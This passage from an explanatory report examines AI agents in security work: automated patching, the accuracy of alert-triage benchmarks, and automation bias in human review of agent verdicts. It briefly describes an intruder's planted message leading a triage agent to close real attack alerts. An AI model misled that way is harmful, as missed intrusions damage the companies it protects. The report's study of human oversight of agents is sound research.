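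Ramp chose tests because its agents struggled to reproduce complicated flaws on a running copy of the system. A test is easier to set up and can stay in the code to catch the same flaw if it returns. But it recreates less of the real environment, so it may miss a protection or weakness that exists only when the whole system is running.

However, people built the pipeline and gave the detectors real examples of flaws from Ramp's own code. OpenAI's playbook also lists Ramp as a case in which agents find, validate and patch issues while "humans review the PRs" (pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting to be accepted into the main code). The "0 humans" therefore most likely refers only to finding the flaws, testing them and writing the patches. A hundred fixes in six days would give the reviewers about 17 a day. Neither source reports how long they spent on each fix or how many they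 rejected, so it is unclear how much human work remained.

Ramp had already run into this problem with Inspect, its general coding agent. According to Port's *Inside the Software Factory*, human review became the bottleneck once Inspect could produce nearly complete pull requests. Ramp now has a separate model review every pull request first, which has cut the wait for useful comments from hours to minutes.

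### Automatic patching at Google

Automatic repair had a public trial before any of these systems, in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest between systems built to find and patch flaws in open-source software by themselves. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta researchers at Georgia Tech, reused 63 crashes from that final to test ten combinations of agent software and models. Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program and a record of the crash, and had to write a patch. Writing patches is an important skill, but the agents in this test start with a proven flaw and don't have to find out who owns the affected software or get a fix into a live system.

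Google has taken automatic patching further into everyday use. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that checks whether its patches fix the root cause, work correctly and break nothing else. Only patches that pass go to a person for review. TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* quotes CodeMender's developers as saying they had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google released a preview of CodeMender to business customers in July 2026, according to Softprom's *Google CodeMender* (2026).

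The numbers for Google's Chrome browser are much larger. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome security team uses AI to find, sort and patch flaws. Paganini's *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (2026) reports that the team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. That is an average of 536 per release, at least 11 times the earlier average. One flaw the AI found had existed for more than 13 years and allowed an escape from the sandbox, the barrier that confines a malicious web page.

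Android Authority reports that fixing agents draft patches, critic agents compare them with Chrome's standards, and test-writing agents produce tests for different operating systems. Other scans look at new code every 24 hours, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

The 1,072 fixes are good evidence that a large team can repair flaws much faster than before. The figure doesn't measure how many of the bugs an attacker could have used, or how much of each repair the agents did. Chrome is an unusually favourable case, because Google controls the code, employs reviewers who know it and can send updates directly to users. Even there, a fix normally takes effect only when the user restarts the browser. According to TweakTown, Google is working on ways to avoid the restart and is issuing security releases more often.

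### Why repair lags behind discovery

Most software has no team like Chrome's behind it. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from Anthropic said that maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had been sent reports of about 1,600 vulnerabilities, and that about 100 of these had been patched. Maintainers may have rejected some of the other reports or still been working on fixes. The speaker described finding vulnerabilities as now "quite straightforward" and said the bottleneck was verification, triage and patching.

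Some of the delay comes from reports that don't deserve a maintainer's time. *Building an agentic harness that outlasts the model*, from the online-shop company Shopify, describes an audit in which a model produced more than 30 candidate vulnerabilities, none of which was still considered serious after validation. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, points out that such reports are easy to trust because an agent supplies an explanation, a suggested severity and often a working demonstration. It advises teams to count only the findings that turn out to be real.

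Agents can do some of this checking. The software company Elastic built a system that assesses vulnerability reports from outside researchers for about $2 each. It agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 reports whose outcomes were already known. A person still makes the final decision on every report. Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, instead has security researchers remove false and duplicate findings before maintainers see them. In its first week, according to CyberMaterial, it produced 64 pull requests and 51 issue reports across 19 projects, which maintainers then had to review.

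Reviewing a genuine fix also takes time. Cloudflare's patching agent takes about five minutes per flaw. If an engineer needed half an hour to review each of the 7,245 findings, the reviews would take about 3,600 hours, or 450 working days for one engineer. The company could run more agents within minutes, but finding more engineers who know what each service is supposed to do would take longer. A reviewer unfamiliar with the service might approve the payslip patch that locks out the clerks.

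Some companies therefore let agents approve the easiest changes. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions, lets its agent approve pull requests that follow well-understood, low-risk patterns and pass everything else to a person. This saves review time, provided the company has correctly judged which changes are low-risk and knows who is responsible when one goes wrong.

Working out which team owns a finding also causes delays, particularly in older companies where the people who built a system have left. OpenAI's teams accepted 90.6% of assignments, which is a good rate for automatic routing. But at that rate, a batch the size of Cloudflare's would leave about 680 findings that no team had accepted.

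Then the fix has to reach the live system. OpenAI's checks found that some patches engineers had merged weren't actually running, though it doesn't say how many. It has kept automatic ticket reopening switched off while it works out how to allow for normal deployment delays. At the software company Atlassian, engineers decide whether to merge a fix, and an agent then confirms that it is live before updating the ticket. One Atlassian team reported resolving more than 120 vulnerabilities in three months with this process.

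At Cloudflare, most of the wait for a fix comes after the agents finish. Its system takes roughly 14 hours to scan a typical repository of about 30,000 lines and prepare pull requests for about 80 flaws. The ten or so most urgent fixes take five days to reach production, and the rest take 15 to 20. Cloudflare staggers them because making 80 changes at once could break the service.

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a Mandiant finding that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability is now minus seven days, so attacks begin on average a week before a patch exists. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull that average down, so it doesn't show that most patches arrive too late. But when attackers find a flaw first, deploying patches faster helps only after the damage has started.

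A temporary block can protect a system until it is patched. Cloudflare now sells a service that proposes firewall rules alongside code patches. The payslip site's owner, for example, could block downloads from outside the office network until the patch was live. This would inconvenience people working from home, but it would also stop an intruder connecting from abroad with an employee's stolen password.

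Temporary blocks are even more useful for software that a company buys, because the company often has no right or ability to change the code. An agent may find a flaw in a supplier's payroll program within hours, but the company then has to wait for the supplier's patch and test it before installing it.

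## How accurate are the agents, and what do their errors cost?

An agent can often prove that a suspected software flaw is real by attacking a copy of the system, but it can rarely test an alert so conclusively. If a payroll clerk's account logs in at an unusual hour, someone may have stolen the password, or the clerk may be on holiday, and the logs may not contain the facts needed to tell which. An agent that wrongly closes the alert may never learn of its mistake. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on cases whose answers they already know, and the results depend heavily on which cases they choose.

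### Precision, recall and 10,000 alerts

Recall is the share of real attacks that an agent flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 are real attacks and 9,950 are harmless. Its agent has a recall of 95%. The table shows an average day at two false-positive rates.

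| | 2% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught (95% of 50) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Attacks missed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless alerts flagged | 199 | about 10 |
| All alerts flagged | about 247 | about 57 |
| Precision | 19% | 83% |

At the 2% rate, four out of five alerts the agent flags are harmless, although it is wrong about only one harmless alert in 50. This is the base-rate problem again. Even if the agent caught all 50 attacks, precision would rise only to 20%.

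Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show the problem. This agent's accuracy is 98%, but an agent that closed every alert without looking would score 99.5% and miss all 50 attacks.

Fifty attacks is also a generous assumption. With one attack in 10,000 alerts, as at the large SOC, even the 0.1% rate would mean about ten false alarms for each attack.

### Why containment needs fewer errors than sorting

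If the agent only sorts alerts, its 199 false alarms waste 33 hours of analysts' time a day, at ten minutes each. That is a lot of time, but the analysts read 247 alerts instead of 10,000, and nobody outside the security team notices the mistakes.

If the same verdicts trigger containment automatically, 199 harmless accounts or computers lose access every day. One of them might be the payroll server the day before payday. Even at the 0.1% rate, the company would wrongly interrupt about ten a day, or 3,600 a year.

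The precision an agent needs depends on the action. If containing a real attack saves an amount B on average, and wrongly containing something harmless costs C, acting on every flagged alert pays off when precision exceeds C / (B + C). Suppose B is $10,000. If wrongly suspending a clerk's account costs $100, the threshold is about 1%, which even the agent with 19% precision exceeds. If wrongly isolating the payroll server costs $30,000, the threshold is 75%, which only the agent with 83% precision exceeds.

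Companies can seldom estimate these amounts well, and staff would probably rebel against 199 suspensions a day even if the formula justified them. The formula also compares automatic containment only with doing nothing. If an analyst could check the alert within five minutes, automatic containment would prevent only the damage an intruder could do in those five minutes, so B would be smaller and the threshold higher.

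The missed attacks do the same damage in both cases if nobody reads the alerts that the agent closes. An intrusion often sets off several alerts, which gives the agent more than one chance to notice it, but these chances aren't independent. If an intruder's fake message about a business trip leads the agent to close the first login alert, the agent will probably close the next one for the same reason.

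### Tests of triage

Tsegai and colleagues built their test from four days of recorded logs that included a staged attack. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to search the logs before deciding whether to close it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

The five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made at most three searches before deciding, performed best. Another design reviewed its own verdicts before submitting them, which corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct verdicts into errors.

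The designs also tended to miss the same alerts. All five missed 26 alerts in common, compared with about nine expected from their individual miss rates if their mistakes had been independent. A second opinion from an agent that shares the same model therefore helps less than one from an agent whose mistakes are independent.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own design, AIDA. One agent investigates and reaches a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, with stricter requirements for closing an alert. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms. It costs about 11 cents per alert, or $1,090 a day for the company with 10,000 daily alerts.

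This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that flagged everything from those two rules would have outperformed AIDA, catching 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Such a filter would fail at most real companies, where broken links and mistyped addresses set off the same rules. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether an agent can tell an attack from a harmless alert of the same kind. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from scanning the website. It did better in a second, more varied scenario, where it caught 19 of 20.

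*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test by Amazon Web Services (AWS) of its own agent. It replayed patterns from 129 past incidents, with variations, in dedicated cloud accounts, for a total of 794 cases. The agent caught 461 of 475 attacks but wrongly flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases. AWS still gives it a combined score of 0.94 out of 1, because the formula weights catching attacks nine times as heavily as dismissing false alarms. That weighting is defensible for sorting alerts but poor for deciding which machines to disconnect.

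AWS also compares the agent with experienced analysts, who it says typically catch 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. The analysts' figures come from operational data rather than the 794 cases used to test the agent, so the agent's apparent lead in catching attacks could partly reflect easier cases.

AWS's agent sometimes reached the correct verdict without investigating thoroughly. AWS's engineers listed the facts that a good investigator should discover beyond those in the alert, and the agent found 41.9% of them in the attack cases. The true overall figure may be lower, because AWS's breakdown by type of attack gives 41.9% as the best result and 18% as the worst. The agent did worst on malicious programs, because its logs recorded activity in the cloud account but not what ran inside each machine.

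The next table applies the error rates from these tests to the company with 10,000 alerts and 50 attacks.

| Agent | Precision in its own test | Attacks missed a day | False alarms a day | Precision at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest design (Tsegai and colleagues) | 99% | about 20 | about 10 | 75% |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 95% | 1 or 2 | about 117 | 29% |
| AWS's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 84% | 1 or 2 | about 2,650 | 2% |

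Precision falls in every row because attacks are much rarer at the company than in the tests. Readers can't use the table to rank the agents, because AWS deliberately made its harmless cases resemble attacks. Its agent would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary alerts. The false-alarm rate in the first row comes from a single false alarm among 1,022 harmless alerts, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

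Some published results rest on even less evidence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested a triage agent on six invented alerts and reports perfect precision and recall. The scores imply that four of the six were attacks. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch all four about once in 16 tries.

### Tests of investigation and response

Other tests begin with a confirmed attack. For *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Microsoft and several universities staged eight attacks on a fictional ski company. An agent starts from one alert and must search 57 tables of logs to answer a question about a later step in the attack, such as which account the intruder used.

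A correct answer earns one point. A wrong answer earns part of a point if it contains a clue on the path to the answer, with 0.4 for the clue nearest the answer, 0.16 for the one before it, and so on. In the 2026 version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average over 589 questions, at 0.606, compared with 0.293 for the much older GPT-4o. That average includes partial credit, so Opus 4.5 answered at most 61% of the questions correctly.

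The test also provides limited evidence of how well agents hunt for attacks without alerts. When the researchers removed the alerts and left only the raw logs, GPT-4o's score in a basic setup fell from 0.26 to 0.21. But every question concerns a real attack and has an answer in the logs. Agents never have to conclude that nothing happened, so their scores don't measure how often they raise false positives.

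*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests models on 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malicious programs running in a sealed environment, plus a second set about reports on attackers. A model scores only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one. Models from 2025 got 23% to 34% of the malware questions right, and 43% to 53% of the others when they read the reports as images. These scores are low but far better than guessing, which would almost never succeed because a question with ten options has 1,023 possible answers. Because the test supplies the evidence, it measures whether a model understands that evidence but not whether an agent would have found it.

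A third test, *SIABench*, evaluates 11 models on incident analysis and triage. Its paper, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), concludes that the models still need better reasoning and reliability. The test has a similar gap. Tsegai and colleagues point out that its triage tasks supply the relevant recording of network traffic with the alert, so the agent doesn't have to choose where to search.

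The most demanding of these tests, *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers cleaning up after an attack. It gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten cloud machines, taken after real attacks in a test environment, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to reconstruct each attack and write a plan for repairing the machine. Three other language models graded the results against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

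Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning. On each of the ten machines, every model left at least one problem undetected or without a planned repair. The models dealt well with problems flagged by an alert, but they often missed traces that triggered none.

They were also better at finding problems than at planning the whole repair. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, at 35 percentage points. In one scenario, an attacker guesses a password, installs a program that mines cryptocurrency and adds several hidden ways to start it again. An agent that removes the program but leaves a scheduled task behind has achieved little, because the task can bring the program back that night. On average, the models found 59% of the checkpoints for such hidden footholds, compared with 75% for the intrusion itself.

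The agents in *SecRespond* only write a plan. Nobody runs it, so the test can't show whether a repair would break the machine, and no live attacker responds. All ten machines were compromised, so the test again doesn't measure false alarms.

### What 95% agreement means

Companies that sell agents usually publish simpler figures. For example, eSentire, which monitors other companies' systems and responds to attacks on them, compared the verdicts of its Claude-based agent with those of its most senior analysts on 1,000 real investigations, and they agreed on 95%. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* calls this figure both "accuracy" and "alignment", but the two differ, because the agent can agree with analysts who are wrong.

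The first difficulty is that Anthropic doesn't say how the agent and the analysts disagreed in the other 50 investigations. Flagging 50 harmless alerts would have wasted a few hours, but closing 50 attacks would have been dangerous. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the 1,000 cases were attacks. If 50 were attacks, an agent that closed every case without looking would also have agreed with the analysts 95% of the time.

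Even with those numbers, agreement would not show that the verdicts were right. An analyst and an agent usually work from the same logs and can make the same mistake. If the intruder's message about a business trip misleads both and they close the clerk's alert, the case counts as a success. Shared mistakes are especially likely at eSentire, which designed its agent to investigate the way its best analysts do. The analysts may also have been wrong in some of the 50 disagreements, in which case the agent did better than its score. Checking would require evidence from outside the investigation, such as a phone call to the clerk.

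Still, 95% is a respectable result. When AWS's engineers labelled the cases for *SIR-Bench*, they agreed with one another on 94.2% of verdicts. If eSentire's cases were about as hard, its agent agrees with senior analysts about as often as experts agree among themselves. The agent got this result with versions of Claude from 3.5 to 4, which Anthropic has long since replaced.

Anthropic also reports that eSentire stops 99.3% of threats on the first machine they reach. Like most containment figures, that percentage can include only the threats that somebody noticed.

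### Why missed attacks are hard to count

An analyst usually discovers a false alarm within hours, after investigating the flagged alert and finding nothing. The company learns of a wrongly closed alert only if the intruder sets off another one or causes visible damage, or if an outsider such as the police notifies the company. That can take months if the intruder is a patient spy.

At the company with 10,000 alerts, the agent closes about 9,750 a day, and two or three of these, or one in 3,900, are attacks. Someone who rechecked a few dozen closed alerts would normally find nothing wrong. The company could truthfully advertise that 99.97% of the alerts its agent closes are harmless, but an agent that closed every alert would score 99.5% on the same measure.

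A company can count an agent's misses properly by staging attacks itself and checking how many the agent catches, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack that somebody thought to stage. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), for example, researchers wrote 26 types of attack and tuned their detectors on the first 16. On the other ten, the recall of the tuned rules fell from 85% to 22%, and that of a detector that combines several signals fell from 97% to 30%.

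These were conventional detectors working on artificial data. A language model may cope better with an unfamiliar attack, because it can draw on general knowledge of how computers and intruders behave. But a team that repeatedly adjusts its agent's instructions until the agent handles the same staged attacks is doing something similar to tuning, and should expect the agent to do somewhat worse on attacks it wasn't adjusted for.

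### What the 2026 survey concludes about full autonomy

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening from 2015 to 2026 and concluded that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions where security is critical. They argue that analysts still contribute knowledge of the organisation, the ability to recognise new kinds of threat, and accountability.

Their main concern is that only a small share of the studies took place in working SOCs, while most used public datasets or simulations. They also found no public dataset that combines real alerts with analysts' verdicts, records of how the analysts investigated, and at least six months of history. Microsoft has released 1.6 million real alerts with verdicts, but without the details of the investigations.

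One of the best results from a working SOC came from a conventional machine-learning filter, not a language model. It caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts at one organisation, with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a hundred times lower than the better rate in the 10,000-alert example. However, the filter had a narrower job than an agent, and no one elsewhere has tested it on the same private data. The study's lead author, Ban, is also one of the survey's authors, but colleagues without that conflict graded the quality of the study's evidence.

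The survey's studies of language models are already old. One of the most important followed 45 analysts who used GPT-4 for ten months, mostly to explain commands and write text. It didn't measure whether their investigations were correct. Newer models are more capable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on *ExCyTIn-Bench*. In the tests of AIDA, Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card, did as well as GPT-4.1.

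Newer models have beaten many of the scores in the survey, but they haven't overturned its conclusion, which rests mainly on the shortage of evidence from real SOCs. *SecRespond* and the test by Tsegai and colleagues both appeared after the survey was submitted in May 2026, but both used staged attacks. The customer grades for Microsoft's hunting agent come from real use, but they measure precision, not recall. According to the survey, filters in working SOCs are usually expected to miss fewer than 2% of attacks. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts in a favourable test, and Tsegai and colleagues recommend using it to support analysts, with human review of high-impact decisions.

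## How do analysts work and judge when agents share the job?

Human review protects a company only if the reviewer notices the agent's mistakes, and an analyst who has already read the agent's verdict may notice fewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by suspending a payroll clerk's account because the agent wrongly flagged a login as an attack, and an error of omission by overlooking a real attack that the agent didn't flag.

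### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how analysts work with Microsoft's triage agent for reported emails. Bono, who works for Microsoft, randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to judge.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
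| Control | 52 | Random | Not shown |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Not shown |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Shown |

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing its verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible explanation taken from a similar email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless. The other 23 (four malicious, 19 harmless) had correct labels. Bono told the Aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its harmless verdicts about 95%.

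Analysts earned between $15 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, because missing an attack usually does more harm than raising a false alarm.

In normal use, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, but the analysts in the trial read all 25. Bono then calculated how the Aware group would have done if they had seen only the emails the agent called malicious. The last column below compares how many malicious emails they would have found per minute with how many the control group found per minute.

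| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The figure of 5.0 is probably more realistic than the 6.5 that the paper's abstract leads with. It is based on the share of malicious emails found in the random sample, and on an accuracy of 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

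Of the 6.5-fold gain, 83% came from not showing analysts the emails the agent classified as harmless, and the other 17% came from its verdicts and explanations. Without the agent, an analyst has to read more than eight emails to find each malicious one. A perfect agent would leave only the malicious emails to read. Any equally accurate filter would have much the same effect, even without explanations.

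Bono concludes that the gain in speed did not reduce protection. With a perfect agent, recall was 88%, compared with 79% in the control group. With the 80% agent it was 70%, because the agent hid a fifth of the malicious emails and analysts recognised 88% of the rest. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, recall was four percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a trial this small could easily miss a real loss of that size, which is larger than the three points Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change.

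### Did the analysts rubber-stamp the agent?

Bono compared the Aware and control groups on all 25 emails to see how the verdicts affected people's judgement. This table gives the share of emails each group got wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrong (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrong (planted) | 46% | 17% |

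The paper says that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. The Aware group accepted the planted false alarm only slightly more often than the control group made the same mistake unaided, and the difference was not statistically significant. Aware analysts also spent 53% longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but two seconds would hardly be long enough to open an email's folder, and the totals suggest minutes.)

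This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. With 56 people in one group and 52 in the other, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 25. About half of each group got the false alarm wrong, so human review was a poor safeguard against this error with or without the agent.

The claim does not hold when the agent judges an email harmless. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict (the Aware group) missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The same trust helped analysts when the agent correctly labelled an email harmless. The Aware group wrongly flagged only 14% of those emails, compared with 35% in the control group.

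Some of the 29-point gap may come from the order of the emails. Aware analysts saw the mislabelled email among 20 consecutive emails that the agent had called harmless, after the suspicious ones. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its error rate would help to separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't publish it.

Other research suggests that experts doing their own jobs are less easily misled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four all used experts on realistic tasks, while five of the nine recruited online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about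 8% of the time, while members of the public did so about 18% of the time.

The verdict swayed Bono's analysts even though they were professionals judging real emails. However, they had no employer to protect and earned more for working fast. Analysts in a real SOC might be more careful, or they might become less careful after months of seeing mostly correct verdicts.

### Remove the reviewer or redesign the review?

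When people review the emails that the agent calls harmless, they miss 46% of its mistakes. Bono argues that they should stop reviewing these emails, since they tend to agree with the agent anyway, and spend their time on the suspicious ones. But if nobody reviews the emails called harmless, all of the agent's mistakes there will be missed.

The other interpretation is that the review needs a better design. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall. It labels 880 emails harmless, of which 24 are malicious. The next table applies the trial's error rates and reading times to those 880 emails.

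| Who reviews the 880 emails | Malicious emails found | Harmless emails flagged | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | about 13 | about 120 | 26 |
| Analysts who don't see the verdict | about 20 | about 300 | 35 |

Either kind of review takes roughly two hours for each malicious email it finds, not counting time spent on extra false alarms. That may be worthwhile if one of those emails would have given an intruder the payroll clerk's password. The employee who reported the email was already suspicious, but colleagues may have received the same message. If the agent missed 5% of malicious emails instead of 20%, finding each one would take about four times as long, and Bono's advice would be much more convincing.

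Analysts could judge a random tenth of the 880 emails in about three and a half hours, without seeing the agent's verdicts. They would find only about two of the 24 malicious emails, but over several weeks the company would learn roughly how many the agent was missing.

When analysts need the agent's opinion, they can record their own first. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. An explanation that shows where each link leads is therefore more useful than the statement "no suspicious links found".

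### The Cloud Security Alliance study

Another randomised study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025) by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, looked at the next stage of the work, investigating alerts that have passed triage. In July and August 2025, the Alliance assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts, either with an agent from the start-up Dropzone AI or with conventional tools from Amazon and Microsoft. One alert concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other a series of failed logins to Microsoft accounts.

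The participants who used Dropzone finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The headline also says they were 22% to 29% more accurate. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the underlying figures for whether they correctly judged that an alert needed further action:

| Alert | With Dropzone | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 29 points |
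| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 22 points |

The improvements are therefore in percentage points. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, which quotes the full report, gives the manual group's accuracy as 86% and 81%, which shrinks the differences to 11 and 4 points. With about 74 people in each group, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The speed results are safer to rely on because the accounts agree on them.

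The Cloud Security Alliance also scored each investigation for completeness against seven expected steps. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the Dropzone group. The Alliance attributes the fall to fatigue, but the analysts handled only two alerts, and the second may have been harder. The smaller fall in the Dropzone group is still evidence in the agent's favour, since both groups worked on the same alerts.

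Participants in both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review interprets this as evidence that AI did not give participants false confidence. However, the manual group made more mistakes on either set of figures and was just as confident, so an analyst's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the verdict is right.

Dropzone had a stake in the result. According to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2025), the company is a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence over its content, and the alliance's own researchers analysed the data. Dropzone AI calls the study "independent" and says it proves measurable benefits in "real-world scenarios", although the alerts were simulated. It also says its agents completely automate first-line triage, which the study didn't test.

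The alliance's article and press release don't report how well analysts did when Dropzone was wrong, the situation Bono found most dangerous. Average accuracy can rise even as people get worse at catching the agent's mistakes, because a good agent makes few of them.

### Who does which part of the work?

Companies generally expect agents to gather evidence and sort cases, while people set policy, judge business context and handle new kinds of attack. Nik Kale, an engineer writing for the professional body ISC2, describes this as a change from operator to supervisor. An analyst who used to decide whether to isolate a computer now reviews whether the agent's decision was within its limits. Kale says reviewing decisions is a different mental task from making them and needs different training.

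The best field evidence comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two doctoral students spent 14 months as analysts in a university's SOC and built an agent called the Companion. It searches logs, identifies the owner of a device and drafts the report that closes a ticket (the record of an alert and how it was handled). It can't change anything in the university's systems. Between late April and July 2026, six other analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets.

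The analysts trusted the Companion's research more than its judgement. They used at least part of its text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. On 34 tickets, they removed the recommended action but usually kept the evidence.

Much of the disagreement arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the Companion lacked. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection rule for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. A tunnel might be alarming on a payroll clerk's laptop, but the analysts knew that students often set them up on their own machines.

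This supports the expected division of labour, but that division can change. Analysts could edit the Companion's instructions, so they could have told it that student tunnels are common. People would then have to decide when such a rule is safe, since an intruder could use the same kind of tunnel.

Banstola and colleagues say their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The analysts did correct mistakes, and one caught an invented web address by asking the Companion where it had come from. But the published counts imply that analysts agreed all 38 times the Companion gave a verdict of harmless. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody checked them independently, and the same kind of verdict misled people in Microsoft's trial. On 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain, so later readers would think those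 cases were clearer than they had been.

Analysts hardly used the Companion until they could easily check its findings. At first it reported them only as text, and analysts tried it on three tickets in four weeks. Then the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, which ordinary software captured so that the model couldn't fake them. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on nearly half of all tickets. The three heaviest users estimated that it saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but nobody had timed their work without it.

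*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for reports and summaries but wanted people to make the core security decisions. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information that they were routine. Others had already gone further, including the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who used a model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, such as one showing the payroll clerk in Leeds and abroad at almost the same time.

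The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of invented facts and leaked data. They blamed time pressure, tiredness and explanations that sound convincing even when wrong. One manager said that when the tool works well, people skip a check because it is easier, then keep skipping it until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check the output.

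Most of them wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This preference makes sense, because people in both Microsoft's trial and the university SOC were more willing to question an alarming verdict than a reassuring one. But it brings back the false alarms that companies bought agents to reduce.

There is some evidence that people and models write better reports together than models do alone. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries became more readable and consistent and took less effort.

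The belief that people should handle new kinds of attack has less support. Several interviewed practitioners expected language models to fail on attacks unlike anything in their training data, but these were opinions, some from early 2025. The Companion's tickets were first-line work, and neither randomised study compared people with agents on an unfamiliar attack. People may well do better on such attacks, but only if they have kept up the skills needed.

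### What happens to skills?

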